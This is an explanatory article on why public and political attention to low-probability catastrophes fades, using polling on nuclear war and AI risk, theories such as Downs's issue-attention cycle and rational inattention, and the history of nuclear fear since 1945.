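# Why Warnings of Catastrophe Lose Attention, from Nuclear War to AI

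## What salience is and how it is measured

Nuclear war is the standard example of a low-probability catastrophe, a danger that is unlikely in any one year but would do enormous harm. Many researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause another, though they disagree widely about how likely that is. Public and government attention to such dangers rises and falls, and it sometimes disappears while the danger remains. Political scientists study this attention as issue salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind, and how high it ranks, without prompting.

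Pollsters in the United States usually measure salience with a question that George Gallup devised in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September 2026, 30% of American adults answered with the government or poor leadership, 13% with inflation or the cost of living, and 10% with immigration. About 1% gave an answer that Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists under "Advancement of computers/technology." Yet when a poll asked Americans about AI directly in October 2026, 64% said that it is developing too fast, as Bull reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

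### How Gallup arrives at 1%

The question is open-ended, so people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,200 adults for its July 2026 round. They could name more than one problem, so the published shares added up to 133%. Gallup reports a margin of error of ±4 percentage points, which applies to shares near 50%. For a share of 1%, or about a dozen people, the margin is under one point but nearly as large as the share itself.

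The figures that Gallup (2026) released in May extend the technology series back to November 2025. The series was at 1% in December, April, August and September and below half a percent in the other seven months. These changes are too small to establish a trend, since half a dozen more or fewer respondents can account for them.

The label also covers more than AI, so it could include someone who worries about smartphones. A worker who expects AI to take her job might be counted under "Unemployment/Jobs" instead. The 1% is therefore a rough estimate of how many people name AI, and it could be too high or too low.

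The share of people who name an issue depends heavily on how broadly the pollster defines each category. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counted individual terms rather than categories, in surveys between October 2023 and May 2025. Only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents used the most frequent term, "inflation". Gallup's shares are larger partly because it counts inflation and the cost of living together. To compare decades, scholars have to re-sort the answers, as Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues did in *Most Important Problem* (2023) when they fitted Gallup's categories to a fixed scheme of policy topics. A new and rarely named issue may not appear in the results at all unless the pollster gives it its own category.

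American answers are also a poor guide to opinion in other countries. In 2025, Gallup asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 107 countries about their country's biggest problem. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), politics ranked first in the United States and only eight other countries.

### Salience, concern and attention

Concern is how worried people say they are when asked directly about a danger. Attention is the time and space people give an issue in searches, news stories, hearings or staff hours. Neither necessarily rises or falls with salience. For example, a person can be very worried about something but rarely think about it.

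The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that measured both belief in the danger and its salience among the same 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Some 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to where people ranked the issue. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes further than the data, because a person who can list only two issues may still care a good deal about a third.

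Writers often treat these ideas as one. Chatham House, a London policy institute, defines public salience as the public's "level of awareness and concern", which combines familiarity with worry. Familiarity is easy to measure separately. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports an early 2026 survey that asked 1,330 adults how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. But people can be familiar with a threat without considering it a priority. Nearly everyone has heard of nuclear weapons, yet very few people name them as the country's main problem.

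A claim that attention has faded also needs to specify whose attention, because salience can differ between groups. Chatham House distinguishes public salience from political salience, the importance that policymakers and political elites attach to an issue, and says that each influences the other. Journalists and editors are a third group with their own habits. Newspapers can cover an issue heavily while legislators ignore it, and a few officials can work full-time on an issue that the public has forgotten.

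### What changes when the wording changes

Gallup asks about problems facing "this country" "today", and both parts of that wording make people less likely to name slow or global dangers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) measured the size of this effect in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. In September 2009 they asked each of 906 American adults one of four versions of the question, chosen at random, and recorded the first problem each person named.

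| Subject of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| The world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| The world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| The world in the future "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% | 2% |

Under the last wording, the environment rose from almost no mentions to first place. A telephone survey two months later gave much the same result, with mentions rising from 2% to 21%. In that survey, 76% also wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into such future problems. A third experiment, with 3,486 people and twelve versions of the question, tested which words mattered. Asking about the world instead of the country added about 10 points to mentions of the environment, asking about the future instead of today added about 6, and including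 the clause about doing nothing added about 2. Changing "important" to "serious" had no detectable effect.

Gallup's wording probably lowers AI's share of answers in the same way, since much of the harm people fear from AI lies in the future and would cross borders. It is hard to guess how much a different wording would raise that share. Nuclear weapons are also a future, global threat, but they never got more than 3% of answers, or about six people in groups of this size.

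There is a deeper difficulty with the question, which Wlezien (2003) set out in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. People who name a "most important problem" are combining two judgments: how much they care about an issue, and how badly things are going on it. Wlezien's model has each person *i* weigh every issue *j* and name the one with the highest score:

$$\text{MIP}_i=\max_j\; b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|^{x}$$

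Here *b* is the importance the person gives the issue, *S* is what the person wants and *Q* is what the person gets, whether in policy or in actual conditions. The exponent *x* allows large gaps between *S* and *Q* to count for more than their size. Suppose *x* is 1 and a voter gives avoiding nuclear war a weight of 0.5 and prices a weight of 0.2. If the voter sees a gap of 1 on nuclear war and 4 on prices, nuclear war scores 0.5 and prices score 0.8, so the voter says "prices". If inflation eases and the gap on prices shrinks to 2, prices score 0.4 and the same voter says "nuclear war", even though neither nuclear war nor the voter's view of it has changed.

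Gallup's records from 1945 to 2000 fit this fairly well. Wlezien found that Americans named economic problems more often when the economy weakened. Mentions of the economy and of foreign affairs tended to move in opposite directions over the whole period, but when the period was split in two, the pattern held only in the half up to 1972. A fall in mentions of some danger may therefore come from bad news about something else. A danger that has not yet done visible damage will also show a small gap, so it will score low even among people who give it a heavy weight. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not solve this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that the two questions produced strikingly similar answers and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

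### Closed questions

In a closed question, the pollster names the issue or offers a list. This is the natural way to measure concern, and it gives far higher numbers than an open question. Pollsters ask about climate change in every format, so it shows how widely the results vary. In April 2026, 1% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change to Gallup. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reports that 39% called climate change "a very big problem" in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,103 adults that same month. AP-NORC's *2026: The Public's Priorities and Expectations* (2025) used an intermediate format, in which people could list up to five problems for the government to work on, and 12% mentioned the environment or climate. Each figure comes from a different question, so none is the true level of concern, and comparisons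 over time are safe only within a single format.

Closed questions can't measure concern about problems the pollster leaves off the list. The full results in Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* cover 13 problems, from health care costs to domestic terrorism, but neither AI nor nuclear war is among them. When pollsters do ask about AI, people express opinions. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed.

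Worry about jobs is less common than opposition to data centers, but it is growing. Saad reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) that 27% of workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Such polls measure what people think when asked about a subject, but they are poor evidence of how often people think about it otherwise.

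An issue can rank above others even if hardly anybody names it first. Polling by the firm Blue Rose Research put AI above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. This is consistent with Gallup's 1% for AI, because climate change and abortion also stood at 1% in Gallup's September table, and guns stood lower. In July 2026 Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%, according to Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026).

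Pollsters also change their methods. Until June 2025, YouGov had people rate each issue and then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since then it has shown them the whole list at once, according to the notes to its *Most important issues facing the US*. A jump in mid-2025 may be partly due to this change.

### Traces of attention

Surveys record what people tell an interviewer. Attention leaves traces that need no interviewer, and each kind has its own gaps.

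Search counts are easy to collect, but they mix motives. Somebody who types "AI" into a search engine may be frightened of it or may want help with an essay. Google's public search index is also relative. It sets the busiest moment in the chosen period at 100, so one large new peak makes every earlier one look smaller. View counts have a different problem because they only go up. Chatham House mentions a film about a nuclear strike on a city, by the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt, with more than 26 million views. In the same passage, it says nuclear weapons have "receded" from public consciousness in recent decades. Both can be true, because a worldwide total gathered over years doesn't measure what viewers were thinking about a week after watching.

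Researchers usually measure an issue's salience in the media by the share of all stories that deal with it. A share is better than a count because a newspaper or broadcast has limited room. But it does not measure whether anybody read the stories, and a simple keyword search counts a story about a product launch the same as a warning of disaster.

Hearings, bills and budgets are records of policymakers' attention. A count of hearings gives an afternoon of speeches the same weight as one session of a long investigation, and it omits classified briefings, where much of the work on catastrophic dangers may happen. Bills are easy to introduce and most fail, so their number reflects what legislators want to be seen doing. Spending is harder to use for show, but budgets change slowly, and a larger one need not mean more safety. Chatham House lists both nuclear modernization and disarmament among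 the things that political salience can affect, and a government that spends more on modernization is attending to nuclear weapons without trying to eliminate them. Staff hours would measure attention most directly, but governments rarely publish them.

Another approach is to ask the people around policymakers. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staffers named AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. This question measures what staffers believe about voters, which may shape what staffers work on, but their own view of the danger could be quite different.

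### Why a small yearly risk matters

Most of these measures cover a day, a month or a year, and over so short a time a low-probability catastrophe looks negligible. Over a lifetime it may not. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the same every year and independent of what happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999, and the chance of getting through fifty in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself fifty times:

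$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 0.049$$

That is about a 5% chance of at least one catastrophe in fifty years, which few people would call small if the catastrophe were a nuclear war. But there is a 95% chance that none happens in that time, so most people who live with such a risk will never see direct evidence of it.

People have to judge the risk of a catastrophe by signals, meaning any public sign that it has become more likely. For AI, there are three main kinds. A public warning is a statement by scientists, officials or company heads that AI could cause a catastrophe. An incident report describes a case in which an AI system or its user caused harm or nearly did. An evaluation result records how a model behaved when testers checked whether it could or would do something dangerous.

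## Theories of why attention fades

Every warning, incident report and test result takes somebody time to read. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon made this problem central to a 1971 essay, writing that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length his example of a pair of rabbits that his neighbors had bought for their daughter. As the rabbits breed, lettuce becomes scarce, and information uses up attention in the same way. Most of the burden falls on readers, so an agency that sends out one more report hardly notices how much of other people's time it takes.

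### Limited room for problems

Organizations easily overlook the attention that information takes up. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) gives Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could read faster too. By the same logic, a government that receives twice as many warnings may give each one half the time. Simon thought that a new office relieves the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A risk unit could do this by reading a hundred reports and sending the minister one page, but not by adding another report to the hundred.

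Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed the essay with Simon, objected that attention involves much more than noticing. He said a person has to recognize what to look at, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. A government can therefore spot a danger and still lose track of it. Deutsch wanted organizations to keep some duplicate channels so that a single bottleneck could not block a message. But somebody still has to rank the messages, and in 1971 Deutsch ranked population growth above climate change because climate science was uncertain. His ranking was defensible, but it gave less attention to a problem that turned out to be serious.

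The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) applied the idea of scarce attention to whole societies. They described newspapers, legislatures, courts and charitable foundations as public arenas, each with a "carrying capacity" that limits how many problems it can handle at once. A newspaper has only so many columns, and a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings. Far more problems exist than the arenas have room for, so people who promote a problem compete to get it into an arena and then to keep it there.

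Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* lists five things that help a problem win attention in this model: dramatic presentation, a steady supply of new angles, support from powerful interests, a fit with the arena's routines, and a connection to some wider cultural worry. A catastrophe that has never happened is harder to present as dramatic or new, because the people warning of it have few events to point to. Scientists' claims about global warming, for example, drew little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

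The internet has not removed the limit on attention. Maratea studied blogs, which can hold any number of claims at almost no cost. The number of blogs grew from about 50 in 1999 to at least 2.4 million in 2004, but almost 90% of them received fewer than 100 hits a day. Readers had no more time than before, and both they and journalists concentrated on a few well-known sites.

Different descriptions of the same problem also compete for attention, a point that *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* takes from Hilgartner and Bosk. Total attention to AI could therefore hold steady while shifting from the risk of catastrophe to jobs or data centers. A count of all stories about AI would not show that shift.

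This is the theory behind crowding out, in which one issue loses attention because other issues take it. This can happen without any change in the danger or in anyone's opinion of it. But the arenas' capacity is not entirely fixed. A newspaper can add pages and a legislature can set up another committee, so one issue can gain attention without the others losing as much. Legislatures also tend to ignore an issue for years and then give it disproportionate attention, which a fixed capacity alone would not explain.

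### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Interest in a problem may also burn out without much help from a rival. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed that most important American domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists, but it alarms only some experts and interest groups.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events frighten the public, which also feels confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
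3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice, partly because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people lose heart, some find the subject threatening and suppress it, and some get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. The agencies and programs that the government created during the alarm almost always survive, so the problem still gets more attention than it did before its discovery.

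The boredom in the fourth stage resembles habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, even when the signal is accurate. Psychologists know habituation best from simple reflexes. An animal that startles at a loud noise startles less by the tenth repetition, but the response returns after a rest, and a different noise can revive it. Public opinion may not work like a reflex, but if warnings regain their effect after a pause or in a new form, that would be evidence of habituation.

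Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. He thought that those that do usually hurt less than 15% of the population, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Nuclear war and an AI catastrophe fit this description only in part. Very few people alive today have lived through a nuclear attack, and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so personal experience does even less to hold attention than it does for poverty or crime. Many people also profit from AI or believe that nuclear weapons protect them. But both dangers are exciting enough that many films are about them. Petersen (2010), in *Revisiting Downs' Issue-Attention Cycle*, points out that Downs wrote only about domestic problems, but argues that with minor changes his model also fits public opinion on international terrorism.

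Downs offered no measurements, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) supplied some in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They counted 2,071 times that the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted these changes by policy area and decade. The busiest decade for each area held between 29% of its changes, for natural resources, and 67%, for the environment. An even spread over the five decades would have put about 20% in each.

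These peaks in government activity came close to the peaks in public salience. Peters and Hogwood studied 12 policy areas that Americans had mentioned in 79 Gallup polls as the country's most important problem. In seven areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public salience, and in four it peaked a decade later. Government activity peaked first only in social welfare. However, measuring by decade could hide a lag of several years in either direction.

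For a danger that persists, Downs's most important claim is the one about the post-problem stage, and the evidence for it is mixed. Peters and Hogwood report that government activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, in five areas where they could compare the two. But their "1930s" lasted less than seven years and their "1970s" ran to mid-1982, which inflates the later totals. Counted per year, changes to transportation agencies fell from about 2.2 before the peak decade to 1.8 after it. The five areas also leave out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and had about a third fewer changes per year afterwards. Activity in defense and welfare did stay much higher than before, so only some peaks leave a lasting increase.

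Researchers who study news coverage disagree about whether the cycle exists. The harshest critic discussed in Fortunato and Penteado's *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (2018) is Howlett, who argued in 2000 that the "cycle" is really a straight line, that Downs was vague about which problems it covers, and that empirical studies had found no sign of it. Fortunato and Penteado reply that McComas and Shanahan had already found one in 1999, in climate coverage by the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1980 and 1995. McComas and Shanahan thought Downs had paid too little attention to the stories journalists built around the issue.

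Other cases fit less well. The discovery of Rice's whale never set off a cycle in the news, according to *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species*. The same article cites research in which issues repeated the second and third stages several times, and research in which broad subjects such as climate change stayed on the agenda indefinitely. In South Korea, news coverage of H1N1 influenza went through five phases of rising or falling attention, according to *COVID-19 Discourse on Twitter in Four Asian Countries*. If the pattern can vary this much, almost any rise and fall in attention can count as a cycle, and any later rise can count as a revival. Downs's account describes well how alarm often ends, but it is not much use for predicting when that will happen.

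### Cascades and the people who start them

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a few people can first bring an issue to the public's attention. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. When some people talk about a danger, others find it easier to bring to mind, so they consider it more likely and talk about it too. Kuran and Sunstein call this chain reaction an availability cascade. It grows because people who know little about a danger learn from what others seem to believe, and people who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

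Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood beside an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. The neighborhood became national news in 1978. They imagine a resident who at first thinks the press is overreacting. She shares her doubts with skeptical neighbors and finds skeptical editorials in the newspapers. As the alarm spreads, fewer neighbors will admit to doubts, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in, and the remaining skeptics have one fewer ally.

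Kuran and Sunstein worry mostly about scares over minor risks. In a footnote, they add that the process that spreads such scares can also dampen concern about very serious dangers and lead to many deaths. If nobody else seems worried about a danger, a person who is worried has reason to doubt her own judgment and keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein offer little evidence of their own for this, so the case for cascades of silence rests mainly on its logic.

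Public discussion of a danger can stop suddenly even when private concern remains. Suppose ten people fear the same danger but differ in how many others must speak up before they will. One speaks regardless, another needs one other speaker, another needs two, and so on up to the most hesitant, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. Now the person who speaks regardless moves away. The most hesitant person has only eight other speakers and falls silent. The next most hesitant then has seven instead of the eight they need, and falls silent too. This continues until nobody speaks, although all nine are as afraid as before. Real groups are never so neatly arranged, and a few people willing to speak regardless would stop the collapse partway.

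Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for those who try to start cascades. They may be activists, officials, journalists or companies, and most probably believe what they say. Attention can fall through loss of sponsors, when these entrepreneurs leave, win or run out of money. Meyer and Imig, in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors*, argue that researchers should study all the groups that share an agenda, because the political environment affects them together. One group's closure may matter little if a dozen others continue, but a change of government could weaken them all.

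Sponsors of a warning sometimes keep campaigning after they win. Kuran and Sunstein describe groups that persuade Congress to hold hearings, win a new law and then use the law to provoke new uproars. But a campaign that ends in a treaty or a one-time ban may leave its organizers with less to do.

### When it makes sense to stop watching

So far, people have stopped attending to a danger because something distracted, bored or silenced them. Economists have also asked when ignoring information is the best choice. In the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims set out in 2003, people choose how much to learn by weighing its benefit against its cost:

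$$\max\; E[u(a,\theta)]-\lambda\, I(\theta;s)$$

Here *θ* is the true state of the world, *s* is the signal a person chooses to receive, and *a* is the action they then take. The first term is the expected benefit of acting on the signal. In the second term, *I* measures how much the signal reduces the person's uncertainty, usually in bits, and *λ* is the penalty for each bit. Simon thought that people cope with too much information by using rules of thumb, whereas in Sims's model they balance the two terms optimally.

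The benefit of paying attention to a warning depends on whether the person can act on it. An official who can order an evacuation gains a lot by learning that a disaster is near. A voter who can neither prevent a nuclear war nor escape it gains almost nothing by following arms control, however large the risk. Her inattention is reasonable, but if everyone reasons this way, politicians feel little pressure to reduce the danger.

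The cost term is less convincing for rare events. A yes-or-no event with a 10% chance has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and one with a 0.1% chance has about 0.01. By that measure, watching for the rarer event should take about a fortieth as much effort. But a radar operator watching for missiles works the same shift whether an attack is likely or not.

Under the theory, it can also be reasonable to lose interest in a danger that does not materialize. Suppose an official believes the yearly risk of a catastrophe is either 10% or 0.1%, with equal odds, and monitors the danger as long as the expected yearly risk exceeds 1%. At the start, the expected risk is 5.05%, halfway between the two.

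A quiet year has a 90% chance of happening if the risk is 10%, and a 99.9% chance if the risk is 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each quiet year multiplies the odds in favor of the higher risk by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.901. After *n* quiet years the odds are

$$\frac{P(10\%\mid n\text{ quiet years})}{P(0.1\%\mid n\text{ quiet years})}=\left(\frac{0.9}{0.999}\right)^{n}$$

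If *p* is the probability that the risk is 10%, the expected yearly risk is 0.1*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*). This equals 1% when *p* is 1/11, or odds of one to ten. The odds are just above that level after 22 quiet years and below it after 23.

| Quiet years | Probability that the yearly risk is 10% | Expected yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 3.79% |
| 10 | 26.0% | 2.68% |
| 20 | 11.0% | 1.19% |
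| 22 | 9.1% | 1.01% |
| 23 | 8.3% | 0.92% |

So the official here is entirely rational in learning from quiet and stopping after 23 quiet years. Stopping is still dangerous, because there is about a one in twelve chance that the yearly risk is 10%. If it is, the chance of a catastrophe within the next ten years is 65%.

The stopping date depends heavily on the starting odds. A colleague who began with odds of nine to one in favor of the higher risk would keep watching for 44 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk never changes. If new weapons or more capable AI systems raise it, the earlier quiet years are poor evidence about the later risk. An official who stops monitoring will also not learn of many near misses that might have justified starting again.

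### Whether survival is evidence of safety

The official treated every quiet year as evidence, but some researchers dispute that step for catastrophes that would kill everyone. An official who is alive to look back over 23 years will find no extinction in them, whether the yearly risk was 10% or 0.1%. If the record must look the same either way, it cannot favor either risk, and the odds stay even. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

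Other philosophers, including Teruji Thomas, think this argument fails. Humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving 23 years at the lower risk and a 9% chance at the higher one, so its survival is evidence for the lower risk. A common comparison is with a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about whether people should take their own existence as given before they weigh the evidence.

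The answer matters much less when a catastrophe would leave survivors. Suppose the official had an even chance of living to record it. Then 23 quiet years would shift the odds to about six to one in favor of the lower risk for someone who takes their own existence as given, compared with eleven to one on the ordinary calculation. Decades without human extinction are harder to interpret, but a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, so the decades without one are some evidence about its yearly risk on either view.

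### How many false alarms are worth it

The official's 1% threshold can come from a simple comparison that forecasters call the cost-loss rule. Suppose a response costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*. If the chance of the event is *p*, doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*, so responding is worthwhile when

$$pL>C\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If the loss is 100 times the cost of responding, *C*, then responding breaks even when 1 in 100 warnings is true. Responding to all 100 costs 100*C*, and responding to the true one saves 100*C*. A warning system with a false-alarm ratio just below 99% is therefore worth obeying, although almost everyone who obeys it will feel foolish afterwards because the warning was false.

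Katja Grace, on her blog *worldspiritsockpuppet*, uses this argument to defend people who warn about AI. She says several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers "cried wolf" over one of OpenAI's earlier GPT models. She knows of nobody who did, but she objects to the assumption that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful. That assumption could lead people who see a real risk to keep quiet, because they expect only one chance to raise an alarm. People can also use the accusation as a tactic. Kuran and Sunstein note that oil and shipping companies brought up the story of the boy who cried wolf when environmental groups used the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to demand stricter rules.

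Still, people who issue warnings should not be able to excuse any number of failures by saying that the event was unlikely. Grace proposes collecting their predictions and scoring them, but this works slowly for rare events. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 44 unrelated disasters and none happens, the forecaster was probably exaggerating, since accurate forecasts would produce such a record less than 1% of the time. If the forecasts were 1% each, the same conclusion would require 459 disasters that didn't happen, and few people issue that many serious warnings in a lifetime.

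The cost-loss rule makes two other assumptions that favor responding. The first is that the response prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the break-even point falls from 99 false alarms to 49. The second is that a false alarm costs only the wasted response, *C*. Laboratory experiments have tested whether false alarms also make people less willing to respond next time. If they do, each one costs more than *C*.

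Governments also receive alarms about many dangers at once. If a catastrophe would cost a million times as much as the response, a government following the rule should respond even when 999,998 of every 999,999 alarms are false. No government has the staff to do that, so governments have to rank the alarms, and one justified warning can displace another.

### Telling the explanations apart

The same decline in attention could come from crowding out, habituation, learning from quiet or loss of sponsors, and the remedy depends on the cause. More frequent warnings might help against crowding out but would make habituation worse. A new organization could replace a lost sponsor but would have less effect on people who have concluded from long experience that the danger is small.

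Habituation and learning from quiet are easy to confuse because both weaken the response over time. Warnings that keep coming true would help tell them apart, because people who are habituating will respond less to each warning, while people who are learning from experience will respond more. It also helps to ask people how likely they think the danger is, since only learning from quiet requires them to believe it has become less likely. The processes can overlap, so a real decline may match more than one row.

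| Explanation | When attention falls | What people say when asked directly about the danger | What brings attention back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | When other issues surge, even if nothing about the danger has changed | Concern and estimates of the risk stay about the same | The competing issues recede |
| Habituation | After many similar signals, including accurate ones | Estimates of the risk need not change, but each new signal causes less alarm | A pause, or a signal of a new kind |
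| Learning from quiet | As years pass without the event, even if no other issue competes | People give lower estimates of the risk | The event itself, or a near miss that people recognize as one |
| Loss of sponsors | After promoters leave, win or lose their funding, sometimes abruptly | Private concern changes little at first, although fewer people speak publicly | New promoters, or new money for the old ones |

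## Surveys of nuclear fear since 1945

Nuclear war has the longest record for testing these explanations, because pollsters began asking about the bomb almost as soon as the United States had used it. But they asked most often when the news was alarming, and they rarely kept asking the same question over several decades. Kause et al. (2026) mapped the research on what people believe, feel and do about nuclear weapons, and found only some evidence that it had moved beyond "occasional, scattered, one-off studies." Following nuclear fear from 1945 to the present therefore requires comparing answers to different questions.

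### The quiet after 1963

In the 1950s the danger of nuclear weapons was hard to ignore. Schools held air-raid drills, American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific, and by 1959 radioactive strontium from such tests was showing up in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that in 1959, 64% of Americans listed "War (especially nuclear war)" as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and the issue soon disappeared from the list. When Gallup asked people in 1969 for the "two or three most important problems" facing the nation, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war.

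The actual decline may have been smaller than the drop from 64% to 16%. Boyer cites two books for these figures, a collection of Gallup polls and *Hopes and Fears of the American People*. If the first figure comes from a question about fears and the second from Gallup's usual question about problems, some of the difference is due to the wording of the questions. But other signs of attention also declined. American magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963, and the Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded when only 25 came in the spring of 1964.

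The arms race had not stopped. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after it than in the five years before. Both superpowers kept developing more powerful or more accurate missiles. Boyer concedes, though, that people had some reason to relax. The chance of a nuclear war depends on how many weapons governments own and how likely they are to use them, and relations between Washington and Moscow improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

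Boyer gives five reasons why public concern about nuclear weapons faded. Treaties created an appearance of progress. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds to show on television. Officials enthusiastically promoted nuclear power as the "peaceful atom", which offset fear of the bomb. The theory of deterrence, which holds that neither side will attack if the other can destroy it in return, reassured some people, and its jargon kept others out of the debate. Finally, the Vietnam War and the student radicals of the New Left drew activists away from the nuclear issue.

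The Vietnam War came too late to have started the decline in nuclear fear, though it is an obvious case of one concern crowding out another. In January 1964, more than a year before the major American escalation in Vietnam, Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the public's acute concern had not lasted. Relief over the treaty and the end of the Cuban crisis fits the dates better.

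The loss of sponsors then made a recovery harder. SANE, the most important group that had campaigned against testing, had won much of what it wanted. Disarmament was the ninth item on the agenda of its July 1966 board meeting, and the other items concerned Vietnam and related matters. In 1969 the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Diplomats kept negotiating arms treaties during these years with little public pressure.

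### The early 1980s

Fear returned around 1980, as relations between the superpowers worsened. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies conducted since 1945. The share of Americans who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% by 1983. About 77% supported a freeze on nuclear arms by both sides. Yet most people rarely thought about the subject, and hardly any wrote to a politician or joined a group. When researchers measured spontaneous concern among college students, about 8% mentioned nuclear war in 1965 and only about 18% did in 1986, after several years of alarm.

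In November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest and its aftermath. Psychologists knew about the broadcast in advance, and dozens of teams studied its effects. Fiske reports that people thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast, but that the increase faded within several weeks. The increase was about as common among people who had not watched, which suggests that the publicity around the film mattered more than the film itself.

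Viewers came away with a bleaker picture of life after an attack, but their views on arms control and their estimates of how likely a nuclear war was did not change. Powell, in a master's thesis on the publicity campaigns of late 1983, suggests that the public may have reached a saturation point. A simpler explanation is that the film showed what a nuclear war would do but offered no new evidence about whether one would happen. It would also be wrong to call the fading habituation, because the signal had stopped, and there was no second film the following month to test whether people reacted less.

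### After the Cold War

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and this time the number of weapons fell along with the fear. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and nearly 15,000 by 2018. Some decline in attention was therefore reasonable, although 15,000 warheads are still enough to destroy every large city on Earth.

In a 2003 national survey, however, most Americans did not think that national or international security had improved substantially since the Cold War. Their worries seem to have shifted, particularly to terrorism. Nuclear weapons ranked very low among public concerns in the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), a study of how campaigners might revive the issue. But many people still expressed strong concern when asked directly. In 2017, 78% of Americans aged 50 and over told Pew that they were very concerned about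 North Korea having nuclear weapons, compared with 42% of those under 30.

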